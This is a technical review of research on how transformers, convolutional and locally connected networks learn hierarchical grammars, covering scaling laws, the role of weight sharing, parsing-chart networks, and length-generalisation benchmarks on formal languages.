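The pair at positions 13–14 is next to the last pair, so it is three rules away from token 16, as in the analysis by Korchinski and colleagues. The pairs at 9–10 and 11–12 are five rules away, and the pairs in the first half of the string are seven rules away. In general, token pairs below the hidden symbol at depth $\ell$ are $2\ell+1$ rules away.

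For a transformer with learned position embeddings, $ab$ at positions 9–10 is a different input from $ab$ at positions 13–14. Suppose it has found out from positions 13–14 that $ab$ and $cd$ have the same parent. Nothing in its design carries this over to positions 9–10, where it has to detect the same fact through a weaker correlation. To learn the hidden symbols up to depth $\ell$, it therefore needs about

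$$P_\ell \approx \frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f}$$

examples.

A convolutional network applies the same filter to both places. Once the filter groups the pairs at 13–14, it groups those at 9–10 and 11–12 as well, and the next layer receives two hidden symbols of depth 1 instead of four tokens. This pair of hidden symbols is only four rules away from token 16. At depth $\ell$, the path consists of the rule that produced the pair of hidden symbols, the rule where the two branches meet, and $\ell$ rules down to the last token. The requirement becomes

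$$\bar P_\ell \approx \frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f}.$$

The two formulas differ by a factor of $m^{\ell-1}$. For the example grammar they give the following numbers, rounded and without constants.

| Hidden symbols known up to depth | Context used | Upper bound on best loss | Examples, transformer | Examples, convolutional network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tokens 13–15 | 0.72 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1 |
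| 2 | tokens 9–15 | 0.35 | 22,000 | 5,500 | 4 |
| 3 | tokens 1–15 | 0.24 | 350,000 | 22,000 | 16 |

At depth 1 there is no gap because both networks have to learn the rules for pairs from the same place, next to the last token.

The loss approaches a floor, the value $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ for an endlessly deep tree. Close to the floor, each further level multiplies the excess loss by about $f$. A transformer needs $m^2$ times as many examples for each further level and a convolutional network $m$ times as many, so

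$$\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}_\infty \sim P^{\,\ln f/(2\ln m)} \;\text{(transformer)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}_\infty \sim P^{\,\ln f/\ln m} \;\text{(convolutional network)}.$$

With $m=4$ and $f=1/4$, the excess loss scales as $P^{-1/2}$ for the transformer and $P^{-1}$ for the convolutional network. To cut the excess loss to a quarter, the transformer needs 16 times as many examples and the convolutional network four times as many. The exponents depend on the grammar (for $v=32$ and $m=8$ they are $-1/3$ and $-2/3$), but the convolutional network's is always twice the transformer's.

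A four-level tree is just deep enough for this power law to appear. In the example, the bounds $\ln N_j$ imply that the excess shrinks by factors of about 1.9, 2.6, 3.5 and 4.0 at the four steps, so only the last two factors are near the limit of $1/f = 4$.

### Three networks and their learning curves

Cagnetta and colleagues tested these predictions on grammars with $s=2$, $L=4$ and several values of $v$ and $m$. They drew 128 new strings for every training step, so a network could gain little by memorising individual strings. They measured the loss on 32,768 test strings and averaged it over eight random grammars.

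The convolutional network had four layers, one for each level of rules. Its filters had width 2 and stride 2, so each window in the first layer covered one pair. Each layer had 512 channels, and adding more made no difference. Training used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 512. The network divides its output by its width, so this rate is less extreme than it looks.

The transformer also had four layers, each with 16 attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. It had learned absolute position embeddings but no feed-forward layers, and a linear layer computed the prediction from the vector at the last position. Its optimiser was Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001. Using a different number of heads, or vectors of 256 numbers, did not change the results.

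On grammars with $v=24$ and $m=6$, the transformer's loss fell in steps, through the best losses possible with 1, 3, 7 and 15 tokens of context. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated these levels exactly for 64 random grammars and averaged them. The hidden layers also became sensitive to deeper parts of the tree in the same order. An earlier experiment by Cagnetta and Wyart supports this reading of the steps. They trained transformers that could see only the end of the string, and the loss levelled off at the step that matched the available context.

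The convolutional network passed through the same levels in the same order but much sooner. For several combinations of $v$ and $m$, the transformer's excess loss followed the slope $\ln f/(2\ln m)$ and the convolutional network's followed $\ln f/\ln m$. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated these slopes from the grammar rather than fitting them to the curves, so the agreement is more convincing than a good fit would be.

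The optimisers could also have explained the difference between the networks, so Cagnetta and colleagues trained the transformer with plain stochastic gradient descent as well, on grammars with $v=16$ and $m=4$. It reached each level later than with Adam, by a constant factor. After they rescaled one of the transformer's curves by this factor, the two overlapped, and the convolutional network's curve was still steeper than both.

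The theory predicts constants less accurately. When Cagnetta and Wyart varied the context length for convolutional networks, the number of examples needed for the first step grew in proportion to it, a factor missing from the formulas, even though that step depends on a single neighbouring token. They point to a known result that when the target depends on only a few of the inputs, the number of examples needed by networks with one hidden layer generally grows in proportion to the total number of inputs.

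### Removing the weight sharing

The third network, a locally connected network, uses the same windows as the convolutional network but has a separate filter for each window. For strings of 16 tokens, it has $8+4+2+1=15$ filters, while the convolutional network has four, one for each layer.

By the argument above, this network should perform like the transformer, because what the filter at positions 13–14 learns doesn't help the filter at positions 9–10. The first two steps should still come as early as they do in the convolutional network, because they require only what the network can learn next to the last token.

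The experiment, again with $v=24$ and $m=6$, agreed with this. The locally connected network's loss followed the convolutional network's through the first two steps. The third step took noticeably more training than it did for the convolutional network, and the fourth was delayed even more. When Cagnetta and colleagues multiplied the number of training steps by a constant, this later part of the curve overlapped with the transformer's.

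Weight sharing therefore accounts for the difference in slope. The locally connected network's windows, number of layers and boundaries between pairs all matched the tree, but its loss still eventually fell at the transformer's rate. The contribution of locality is harder to determine. The remaining difference between the locally connected network and the transformer is a constant factor, but the two also differ in other ways, such as using fixed filters rather than attention. The comparison also didn't include a network that shares weights without having local windows matched to the tree, so it doesn't show that sharing would be enough by itself.

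Cagnetta and Wyart had already noticed in 2024 that the third step came too early in convolutional networks, and suggested weight sharing as a possible cause. They could not test this systematically because the later steps required too much data. Their experiment used $v=64$ and $m=8$. With these values, the formula predicts that the transformer's fourth step occurs at about 150 million examples, but their largest training sets had about 4 million.

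### When sharing helps

Weight sharing is often explained as pooling evidence, since one filter learns from every position in the input. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated this effect exactly for a simpler problem without hidden symbols, in which a two-layer network learns to imitate a convolutional network on random inputs. If the inputs at different positions are independent, the locally connected version follows the same learning curve as the convolutional one but takes $n$ times as many training steps, where $n$ is the number of positions. Correlations between positions can reduce the advantage of weight sharing.

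Pooling alone can't explain the gap in the RHM. For $m=6$, the predicted gap at depth 3 is a factor of 36, although the first layer has only eight positions. The additional gain comes from differences in signal strength between positions, because the network learns a rule where the signal is strongest and applies it where the signal is too weak to learn from.

This also explains why weight sharing brings no such gain in root classification, where every pair of tokens is $L$ rules away from the label, so no position is easier to learn from than any other. This may be partly why Parley and colleagues, who studied root classification on trees of varying shape, found similar scaling for convolutional networks and transformers.

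Other work confirms that the benefit depends on the problem. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) describes a task in which the label depends on a short run of neighbouring bits, and proves that locally connected networks can learn it about as well as convolutional ones. Mori and Weber also cite a result on kernel methods, which, like the lazy networks described earlier, do not learn new features. For these methods, locality determined the exponent of the learning curve and translation invariance did not, which is the reverse of the result for the RHM. The two results are compatible because kernel methods do not form hidden symbols that they could reuse at other positions.

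### Limits of the comparison

The convolutional network had a considerable advantage, since its filter width, stride and number of layers all came from the grammar. The locally connected network had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain the difference in slope. Weight sharing works so well here only because the tree has a fixed shape and the same rules apply everywhere on a level. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that transformers might do better when the shape varies and attention can adapt to it.

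The scaling laws also lack a proof. They rest on the assumption that a network discovers a hidden symbol as soon as the relevant correlation can be distinguished from noise. The theorem by Ren and colleagues covers convolutional networks that learn root classification one layer at a time, but not last-token prediction or transformers.

The missing feed-forward layers probably matter little. Cagnetta and Wyart reported that leaving them out, along with residual connections and layer normalisation, did not affect performance on RHM data. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) have since trained a complete five-layer GPT-2-style transformer on strings of 32 tokens, with $v=32$ and $m=8$. Its loss on the last token again fell through plateaus at the levels predicted by the theory. They did only a single run on one grammar, and did not measure a slope or train a convolutional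 network for comparison.

Their experiment also suggests that the gap between convolutional networks and transformers may be smaller in ordinary language-model training than in last-token prediction. The GPT-2-style transformer learned to predict every token, and came within 0.007 of the lowest possible loss at every position after seeing 268 million different sentences four times each. For this grammar, the last-token formula for transformers gives 5.7 billion sentences, about twenty times as many. The formula omits constants, so the comparison is rough, but training on every token could explain the difference. The first pair of tokens is nine rules away from token 32 but only three from token 3, so a transformer that also has to predict token 3 gets a strong signal about a pair that is very hard to learn from the last token alone.

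The most important open question concerns the position embeddings, because the explanation for the transformer's slower progress depends on them. Many transformers use relative positions, which encode the distance between two tokens rather than their places in the string. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) proves that self-attention is translation equivariant with relative positions, meaning that shifting the input only shifts the output, but not with absolute positions. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites a 2020 result that self-attention with relative positions can become similar to convolution by concentrating on nearby tokens. Such a transformer could in principle reuse at positions 9–10 what it has learned at 13–14.

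Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with relative positions, and the outcome is not obvious. In an RHM, the same rules apply after a shift by two tokens but not after a shift by one, because tokens 13 and 14 form a pair while tokens 14 and 15 belong to different pairs. A transformer with relative positions would still have to work out where the pairs begin, for instance by counting back from the end of the string. A convolutional network with stride 2 has this information built in.

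## Experiments on varying trees: dilated filters, ordinary convolution and [CLS] transformers

In last-token prediction on fixed trees, weight sharing made convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers did. Parley and colleagues compared the two on root classification in the varying-tree RHM and found that the amount of data they needed grew at the same rate. They also built a third network around the parsing chart, which shows how much a learner gains when the possible splits of a span are built in.

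### The ordinary convolutional network

Each token enters the network as a list of $v$ numbers, with a 1 for its own symbol and 0 for the others. Parley and colleagues rescale this list to mean 0 and variance 1. For $v=16$, the token's own entry becomes about 3.9 and the others about −0.26. They then add blank positions, filled with zeros, to the end of each sentence until it reaches the maximum length of $3^L$. The network has no bias terms, so a window of only blanks gives an output of zero. Centring the sentence among the blanks made no appreciable difference.

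The CNN has $L+1$ convolutional layers with filters of width 4 and stride 2. With this stride, a width of 3 would be too narrow, because windows starting at tokens 1, 3 and 5 would not contain the whole of a triple at tokens 2–4. Each layer applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and a linear classifier then computes a score for each label.

For two and three levels, Parley and colleagues pad to 10 and 30 positions instead of 9 and 27, so that the later layers have enough positions. Anyone who rebuilds the network will also need padding inside the layers, because without it 10 positions shrink to 4 and then to 1, which leaves nothing for the third layer. One extra zero at each end of every layer's input would give lengths of 10, 5, 2 and 1 for $L=2$, and 30, 15, 7, 3 and 1 for $L=3$.

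The experiments were meant to measure the effect of data, so the network had to be wide enough that extra channels made no difference. Parley and colleagues suggest $H \approx 2vm_3$ channels as a safe rule, which is twice the number of ternary rules per level. In most cases 1,024 channels were more than enough. To keep training stable at large widths, they draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with variance 1, scale the hidden layers by $1/\sqrt{H}$ and the last layer by $1/H$, and set the learning rate to $H$. The untrained network then gives every label nearly the same score, so its loss starts near $\ln v$, the loss from random guessing.

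Parley and colleagues train each network by stochastic gradient descent without momentum, in batches of 128, on a fixed set of $P$ labelled sentences. Because some sentences fit several labels, the training loss cannot fall to zero. They therefore stop when the loss on 20,000 test sentences levels off or rises, and keep the best version of the network. Using the test sentences to choose the stopping point makes the results look slightly better than they should. Each reported loss is an average over ten runs, each with a new grammar, new sentences and new initial weights.

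### Filters stretched over the parsing chart

The Inside Neural Network (INN) is also convolutional, but it has a vector of $H$ numbers for every start position and span length that the grammar allows. These vectors correspond to the entries of the inside algorithm's chart. Each layer has one binary filter with two weight matrices, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and one ternary filter with three.

On $abcde$, the first layer applies the binary filter to $ab$, $bc$, $cd$ and $de$, and the ternary filter to $abc$, $bcd$ and $cde$. The second layer has to compute a vector for the whole string, which can split as 2-3 or as 3-2. Writing $h_{i,\lambda}$ for the vector of the span that starts at $i$ and has length $\lambda$, one way to do this is

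$$h_{1,5} = \phi\big(B_1 h_{1,2} + B_2 h_{3,3}\big) + \phi\big(B_1 h_{1,3} + B_2 h_{4,2}\big).$$

The first term combines $ab$ with $cde$, and the second combines $abc$ with $de$. Both use the same matrices, so whatever the filter learns from one split also applies to the other.

The filters are dilated because of how the program stores the spans. It puts them in a single row, ordered by start position and then by length:

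$$ab,\quad abc,\quad bc,\quad bcd,\quad cd,\quad cde,\quad de,\ \dots$$

For the 2-3 split, the program places $B_1$ at slot 1 and $B_2$ at slot 6. For the 3-2 split, it places them at slots 2 and 7. The rest of the stretched filter is zero. The filter moves two slots at a time, which is one token in the sentence.

Parley and colleagues specify that the layer adds up the outputs for all splits, but not whether it applies the ReLU before or after adding. If it added first, it would compute $B_1(h_{1,2}+h_{1,3}) + B_2(h_{3,3}+h_{4,2})$ and lose the information about which left part belongs with which right part, so it could not distinguish a string with the candidate pairs $PQ$ and $RU$ from one with $PU$ and $RQ$. The formula above avoids this by applying the ReLU to each split before adding, much as the inside algorithm multiplies the two parts of each split before it adds up the splits.

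In a two-level grammar, the second layer covers spans of 4 to 9 tokens, with four possible binary splits and eight ternary ones. The top layer of a three-level grammar has 36 binary and 216 ternary splits, which all reuse the same five matrices. The INN is therefore no larger than the CNN. At $L=3$ and equal width, it has about $10H^2$ weights beyond the first layer, compared with about $12H^2$ for the CNN.

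The top layer computes one vector for each possible sentence length, and the network passes only the vector for the actual length to the linear classifier. It calculates the length from the sum of the squared inputs, to which every token contributes the same amount and blanks contribute nothing. The design supplies the number of levels, the two rule sizes, the possible splits and the sentence length, but the network has to learn the rules themselves in training. The INN uses the same initialisation, optimiser and stopping rule as the CNN so that the two can be compared.

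### The transformer

The third network is a standard encoder-only transformer. It uses a learned linear map to turn each token into a vector of 512 numbers, then adds a learned position vector. Each layer has 16 attention heads of width 32, followed by a feed-forward network with 2,048 hidden units, with layer normalisation in between. The network predicts the label from a [CLS] token, which is an extra symbol in the vocabulary.

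Parley and colleagues increased the transformer's vector size and number of heads until further increases brought no improvement. They do not report the number of layers, so anyone replicating the work would have to choose it. They trained the transformer with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, using a tuned learning rate of 0.0005.

### Three tests of the convolutional network

The theory predicts that, at fixed depth, the number of sentences needed grows as $v\,m_2^{L-1}m_3$. If so, learning curves for grammars with different $v$ should coincide once each training set size is divided by this quantity. Parley and colleagues tested this on the CNN in two regimes of low global ambiguity.

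| | $f=1/v$ | $f=1/4$, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size $v$ | 8 to 20 | 8 to 24 |
| Binary rules per symbol | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| Ternary rules per symbol | 8 to 20 | 16 to 144 |
| Predicted growth of $P^*$ | $v^2$ | $v^5$ |
| Increase from smallest to largest $v$ | 6-fold | 243-fold |
| Increase in the number of ternary rules per level | 6-fold | 27-fold |

The curves collapsed onto each other in both regimes. The $v^5$ result is much stronger evidence for the theory than the $v^2$ result. At $f=1/v$, the predicted $v^2$ is also the number of ternary rules at each level, so any learner that has to see every rule a certain number of times would show the same growth. At $f=1/4$, the number of rules grows as $v^3$. The theory predicts the additional factor of $v^2$ because the correlations between the tokens and the label weaken.

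Neither test determines the exponent precisely. Because $v$ varies by a factor of 2.5 or 3, an error of 0.5 in the exponent would separate the outermost curves by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7, which is small on a logarithmic axis that spans several powers of ten.

To test the effect of depth, Parley and colleagues measured $P^*$ for CNNs with $f=1/v$ and two, three and four levels, defining it as the training set size at which the loss crossed a fixed threshold. They then estimated the same quantity from the sentences alone, without a network. For a triple $abc$ near the middle of a typical sentence, they computed

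$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \Pr(y \mid abc) - 1/v \rVert^2}{\lVert \widehat{\Pr}(y \mid abc) - \Pr(y \mid abc)\rVert^2},$$

where $\widehat{\Pr}$ is the estimate from $P$ sentences and the norms run over all labels $y$. The numerator measures how much the triple reveals about the label, and the denominator measures the sampling error. They averaged the ratio over all ternary rules and recorded the $P$ at which its inverse fell to 0.5.

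The two estimates agreed closely for every depth and vocabulary size. The choice of 0.5 affects the overall level of agreement, but a single threshold cannot produce the right growth with both $v$ and $L$. The network therefore seems to succeed at about the point where the weakest correlations in the theory become measurable.

All these grammars have little global ambiguity, so a network can classify their sentences well by working out which labels are possible, as CYK does. The tests therefore don't show whether the CNN learned the probabilities that the inside algorithm computes.

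In shallow grammars, the difference would hardly affect the loss even if global ambiguity were common. In a two-level grammar, a string of six tokens can split as 3-3 or as 2-2-2. The first split is twice as likely because it uses one fewer rule. At $f=1$, both splits always fit, so the ideal classifier gives the two resulting labels probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If a network identified both labels but gave each a probability of 1/2, its average loss over all sentences would be only about 0.01 above the minimum of 0.70.

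### The ranking of the three networks

Parley and colleagues compared the three networks on grammars with $f=1/v$ and two or three levels. For each network, the curves for different vocabulary sizes collapsed onto one another when they divided the training set size by $v^2$. The INN needed the fewest examples and the transformer the most, with the CNN in between. The gap between the INN and the transformer is large at $L=3$, but they report no ratios. The logarithmic axis for training set size at that depth has marks from 10 to 10,000 times $v^2$, or 4,000 to 4 million sentences for $v=20$.

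They attribute the ranking to inductive bias, and the designs suggest a more specific explanation. The INN applies the same ternary filter to every triple, so it needs to learn each bottom rule only once. The CNN moves two tokens at a time, so a triple can occupy slots 1–3 or slots 2–4 of a window, and the filter has to learn both cases. It also has to encode where in the window a unit lies, because the next layer uses this to determine which candidates are adjacent. The transformer has a separate vector for each position. At $L=3$ a triple can begin at any of 25 positions, and the architecture has no built-in constraint that the same rule applies at all of them.

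This explanation is an inference. Parley and colleagues did not test it by removing one property at a time. The transformer was also trained with a different optimiser, Adam, from the INN and the CNN. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained a transformer on last-token prediction with both Adam and plain gradient descent, Adam was faster by a constant factor. If the same holds here, Adam reduced the transformer's disadvantage. The difference in optimisers doesn't affect the comparison between the INN and the CNN.

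### Why a constant factor here and an exponent there

In last-token prediction, the transformer needed more data than the convolutional network by a factor that grew as a power of $m$, the number of rules per symbol. In root classification, the gap appears to stay constant as the vocabulary grows, probably because the two tasks distribute information differently over the string.

In last-token prediction, a shared filter can learn a rule near the end of the string, where the correlation with the target is strong, and apply it near the start, where the correlation is weak.

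Root classification offers no such gain, because every token is exactly $L$ rules below the label on both fixed and varying trees. The first and last tokens do have a small advantage. The first is always a first child and the last is always a last child, so the averaging over child positions that weakens the signal elsewhere doesn't affect them. By the formula for the signal, this makes their signal about twice as strong per level, regardless of the number of rules.

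A shared filter therefore benefits mainly from having more positions rather than better ones. If evidence from different positions were independent, pooling it could reduce the data requirement by at most a factor of about the sentence length, which is typically 6 tokens at $L=2$ and 16 at $L=3$. For a given depth, this limit doesn't depend on the vocabulary size $v$, so pooling can lower the data requirement but not change how it grows with $v$.

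This argument implies that the gap may widen with depth, by up to 2.5 times per level. The gap would then look like a difference in exponent when measured against sentence length instead of vocabulary size. The published comparison covers only two depths, too few to check this.

The comparison also could not have revealed a gap like the one in last-token prediction. At $f=1/v$ each symbol has a single binary rule, so $m_2$ and all its powers equal 1. If the transformer needed $v\,m_2^{L+1}m_3$ examples, its curves would also collapse under $v^2$. The experiment rules out an extra factor of $v$ or $m_3$. A test at $f=1/4$ with $v$ from 8 to 24 would be more informative, because an extra factor of $m_2$ would separate the transformer's curves by a factor of three. Parley and colleagues report results in that regime only for the CNN.

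They expect the theory to extend to next-token prediction on varying trees. By analogy with the fixed-tree result, hidden symbols $\ell$ levels above the tokens should require about $v\,m_2^{2\ell}m_3$ sentences, which corresponds to the transformer's law on fixed trees. If shared filters again let a convolutional network reuse rules learned near the target, it should need fewer sentences by some power of $m_2$. The two tasks would then differ on varying trees as well, but no experiment has tested this yet.

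### Does good classification imply parsing?

Parley and colleagues argue that the networks' low loss is evidence of parsing. Whether it is depends on how low a loss a learner could reach without rebuilding the hidden tree.

A network could instead memorise sentences. Parley and colleagues think the chance of a test sentence also occurring in the training set is negligible, but this is not true of their smallest grammars. With two levels and $f=1/v$, each label has only one sentence of four tokens, because every symbol involved has only one binary rule. These $v$ sentences make up an eighth of the data. A training set of $10v^2$ sentences already contains about a third of the test sentences, counting repeats. With three levels and $v=20$, even $100v^2$ training sentences contain only about 3 per cent of them.

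Memorisation still cannot explain the collapse of the curves. At $f=1/v$, about $v^{k+1}$ sentences share a given tree shape with $k$ ternary rules. A learner that stored sentences would therefore learn those with different $k$ at different powers of $v$, and no single rescaling could align its learning curves. At $f=1/4$, the language is far too large for memorisation to help.

A network could also count which triples occur and add up the evidence each gives about the label, without combining them into larger units. For $L=3$, $v=16$ and $f=1/4$, the signal formula gives a rough estimate that a single triple lowers the expected loss by only about 0.008. A typical sentence has 14 overlapping triples, so together they could lower the loss by about 0.1 from the guessing loss of 2.77. A network whose loss comes close to zero must be doing much more than adding up evidence from separate triples.

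The argument is weaker at $f=1/v$. For $v=20$, the same estimate gives about 0.16 per triple, which is enough for simple counting to remove a good part of the loss. An incomplete parse can also be enough to determine the label. Suppose a learner has identified the first two of the root's three children and knows that a third follows. In about 37 per cent of cases, no other ternary rule begins with those two symbols, so the label is already certain. At $f=1/4$ and $v=16$, about four other rules would still fit on average. The three-way comparison used $f=1/v$, so it provides less evidence of parsing by the INN and the transformer than the $v^5$ experiment does for the CNN.

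No theorem excludes every other efficient method, either. Even for fixed trees, Ren and colleagues describe the separation between deep and shallow networks as conjectured. In a summary for general readers, Parley and colleagues conclude that the networks use the proposed mechanism. The agreement on sample size makes this plausible, but a different procedure using the same weak correlations would need a similar number of sentences. The loss doesn't show whether a network stores the boundaries of each unit, or whether it subtracts the signal of pairs from that of triples as the algorithm does.

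### Small grammars and familiar sentences

The low value of $f$ in the comparison also makes parsing easier, because fewer stretches of tokens fit a rule by chance. A 16-token sentence has about six of these false candidates at $f=1/4$, but only about one at $f=1/20$. The comparison is therefore a weak test of how well an architecture resolves local ambiguity. Attention that adapts to each sentence might be more useful when there are many false candidates, but the experiments don't test this.

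The INN's advantage depends on correct information about the grammar. If some rules had four children, it would need another filter and a new set of splits. The CNN is less specialised, although its window width also comes from the rule sizes. The transformer has to learn even which positions are neighbours. The ranking shows how useful correct assumptions are on these grammars, but not how the networks would compare if the assumptions were wrong.

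The grammars are also shallow. The CNN experiments go up to four levels, with a typical length of 39 tokens, and the comparison stops at three. All test sentences come from the same distribution as the training sentences, so the networks are never tested on a length or depth that training excluded. The longest permitted sentences are too rare to affect the results much. At $L=3$, a sentence reaches the maximum of 27 tokens only if all 13 of its rules are ternary, which happens once in 8,192 sentences. A test set of 20,000 contains two or three such sentences on average, so a network could misclassify all of them without visibly changing its average loss.

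## Tests on longer and more deeply nested strings

The experiments on varying trees did not test length generalisation, so the evidence on it comes mainly from languages with recursion, where longer strings need no new rules.

### Fifteen tasks and a limit of 40 tokens

Delétang and colleagues started this line of work with an experiment that trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. Each task is a function that turns one string into another. The network reads the input, followed by one blank token for each symbol of the answer, and outputs a symbol at every blank. Training inputs have 1 to 40 tokens, and test inputs have 41 to 500. Every model in the main experiment trains for a million steps on newly drawn strings, so a failure can't be due to too few short training examples.

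Four of the tasks are context-free, in the sense that they need a stack. In Reverse String, the network turns $aabba$ into $abbaa$. In Stack Manipulation, it receives the contents of a stack and a list of push and pop commands, and outputs the final contents. In Modular Arithmetic, it evaluates a bracketed expression modulo 5, so the answer for $-(1-2)\cdot(4-3\cdot(-2))$ is 0. In Solve Equation, it receives a similar expression with one number replaced by an unknown, along with the result, and finds the missing number.

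The transformer is encoder-only and has five layers. It comes in five versions: one without position information, one with the usual sine and cosine embeddings, and three with newer schemes in which attention depends on the distance between tokens. Delétang and colleagues compare it with a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and two recurrent networks with an external memory:

- The Stack-RNN has a stack of vectors. At each step it computes weights for pushing, popping and doing nothing, and the new stack is the weighted mixture of the three results. Because the mixture changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train it.
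- The Tape-RNN can write to a tape and move along it in both directions. It can also jump by exactly the length of the input. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) points out that the designers supplied this move by hand and that the network's best scores depend on it.

The score is the percentage of correct answer tokens, averaged over all test lengths. Delétang and colleagues report the best score across ten random starts and several settings, because they want to know whether a network can learn the task at all. They count a score of 90 or more as success. The table below gives the scores on the context-free tasks, including those of a convolutional network they tested in an appendix.

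| Task | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Convolutional | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Manipulation | 56.0 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse String | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Modular Arithmetic | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Solve Equation | 51.0 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 20.1 | 56.2 | 64.4 |

Only the two networks with external memory succeed on the first three tasks. The other scores are less impressive than they look. A network that got 40 tokens of every reversed string right and guessed the rest would score 61, so a score of about 60 on Reverse String doesn't require any ability beyond the training lengths. In Modular Arithmetic, random guessing gives 20, but always answering zero probably gives about 31. Zero is the most likely answer because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is. In a separate test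 with transformers of different sizes, six of the 15 versions scored exactly 31.0.

No network solves the Solve Equation task. Delétang and colleagues explain that a machine would have to evaluate the expression for every possible value of the unknown and then compare the results.

An external stack does not guarantee success either. An LSTM with a stack scored 100 on the first two tasks but only 61.0 on Modular Arithmetic. A third design, which tracks many possible stacks at once, scored 59.2, 62.4 and 35.8 on the same three tasks, although it needed so much computer memory that it had to train on smaller batches. Even the Stack-RNN, whose best score on Modular Arithmetic was 96.1, averaged only 75.8 over its ten starts, so gradient descent does not always find the right use of the stack.

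In the successful runs, the Stack-RNN used its stack as a programmer would. In Reverse String, it pushed every token until the first blank and then popped them one by one. In Modular Arithmetic, it pushed the result so far at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one. When the training strings had fewer than 10 tokens, the Stack-RNN failed on longer strings, and Delétang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the short ones.

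### Why the transformer and the convolutional network failed

More training and more layers didn't help the transformer. On Reverse String, the version with relative positions scored 61.6 with 5 layers and 100,000 training steps, and 50.0 with 25 layers and 10 million steps.

Delétang and colleagues blame the position encodings, which take on new values in longer strings. After the first layer, the transformer's activations for strings of 50 tokens resembled those for 40 tokens, but at 150 tokens they were completely different. A recurrent network avoids this problem because it applies the same step to each token, regardless of position.

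Averaging also makes counting harder in longer strings. One regular task asks for the final position after a series of moves around a cycle of five places, so the network has to count the moves of each kind. A head that attends equally to all tokens computes the proportion of each move instead of the number, and one extra move changes the proportion less in a longer string. The transformer scored 61.9 on this task. Its activations for the five possible answers formed clear clusters in short strings, but the clusters merged as the strings grew.

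The convolutional network has a simpler problem, its limited range. It has five layers, with filters up to 11 tokens wide. If the filters move one token at a time, each output depends on at most 25 tokens on either side. In Reverse String, the first answer token is a copy of the token just before it, the second of the token three places back, the third of the token five places back, and so on. Only the first 13 answer tokens have sources within range. The network has to guess the rest, which would give a score of about 53.6, and it scored 53.0.

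The same limit affects easier tasks. The convolutional network scored 50.1, no better than guessing, on Even Pairs, a regular task that amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols match. By this calculation, it couldn't have solved the longer training strings either, so the result is not a fair test of whether convolutional networks can extend a rule they have learned.

Arpit Bansal and colleagues (2022) avoided this limit with the earlier network that added layers for longer strings, but it computed running sums, which doesn't need a stack. The other experiments on context-free languages described below used only transformers and recurrent networks, so there is very little evidence on how well convolutional networks handle context-free languages on strings longer than those they were trained on.

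### Accepting and rejecting strings

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Alexandra Butoi and colleagues object that these tasks don't test what the Chomsky hierarchy describes. The hierarchy classifies recognisers, machines that accept the strings of a language and reject all others, whereas these tasks involve functions from strings to strings. In Reverse String, for instance, the possible inputs and outputs are all strings made from two symbols, which is a regular language.

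Delétang and colleagues trained networks to compute functions of strings rather than to recognize grammatical ones. They avoided recognition because a classifier can't learn without ungrammatical strings, and there is no general recipe for a sufficient set of them. They argue that computing these functions takes the same machines as recognition, except that the machines also produce output.

Butoi and colleagues propose such a recipe. It needs only a way to draw strings from the language and a way to test whether a string belongs to it. Half of all examples are grammatical. To make an ungrammatical one, they use one of two methods with equal probability:

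1. They draw a length and then a completely random string of that length.
2. They take a grammatical string and insert, delete or replace one or more symbols at random. Small numbers of edits are much more likely than large ones.

Random strings are often too easy to reject, so the researchers also make ungrammatical strings by altering grammatical ones. For example, changing one bracket in "[()[]]" makes it ungrammatical, but it still looks much like a correct string. If a string meant to be ungrammatical happens to be grammatical, they try again.

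The FLaRe benchmark has 18 languages, of which seven are regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. Many correspond to earlier tasks. For example, Reverse String becomes Marked Reversal, whose strings consist of a word, a marker and the same word backwards, as in 001#100. Unmarked Reversal omits the marker, so the network also has to find the middle.

Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 parameters, on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols. They tested the models on strings of up to 500 symbols.

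They separated two questions that earlier work had mixed. The first is which rule a network learns when its data fit several rules that agree on short strings. To test this inductive bias, they used only short strings for validation, which determined when training stopped and which version of the network they kept. They report the average of ten runs with the training objective that worked best. The second question, which they call expressivity, is whether training can find the right rule at all. For this test the validation strings had up to 80 symbols, which favoured networks that handled longer strings, and they report the best of 40 runs.

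The accuracies on the context-free languages and on one bracket language are as follows, in per cent.

| Language | Transformer, bias | RNN, bias | LSTM, bias | Transformer, best | RNN, best | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Stack Manipulation | 66 | 84 | 75 | 87 | 93 | 91 |
| Marked Reversal | 64 | 70 | 74 | 87 | 95 | 95 |
| Unmarked Reversal | 58 | 72 | 76 | 63 | 81 | 88 |
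| Two kinds of bracket, depth up to 3 | 70 | 95 | 91 | 82 | 100 | 98 |

Majority was the only non-regular language that any network mastered. Mastering it isn't evidence that a network learned tree structure, because a single counter is enough to compare the numbers of 1s and 0s. The transformer fell just short of a perfect score even on Majority. Larger networks mostly did no better.

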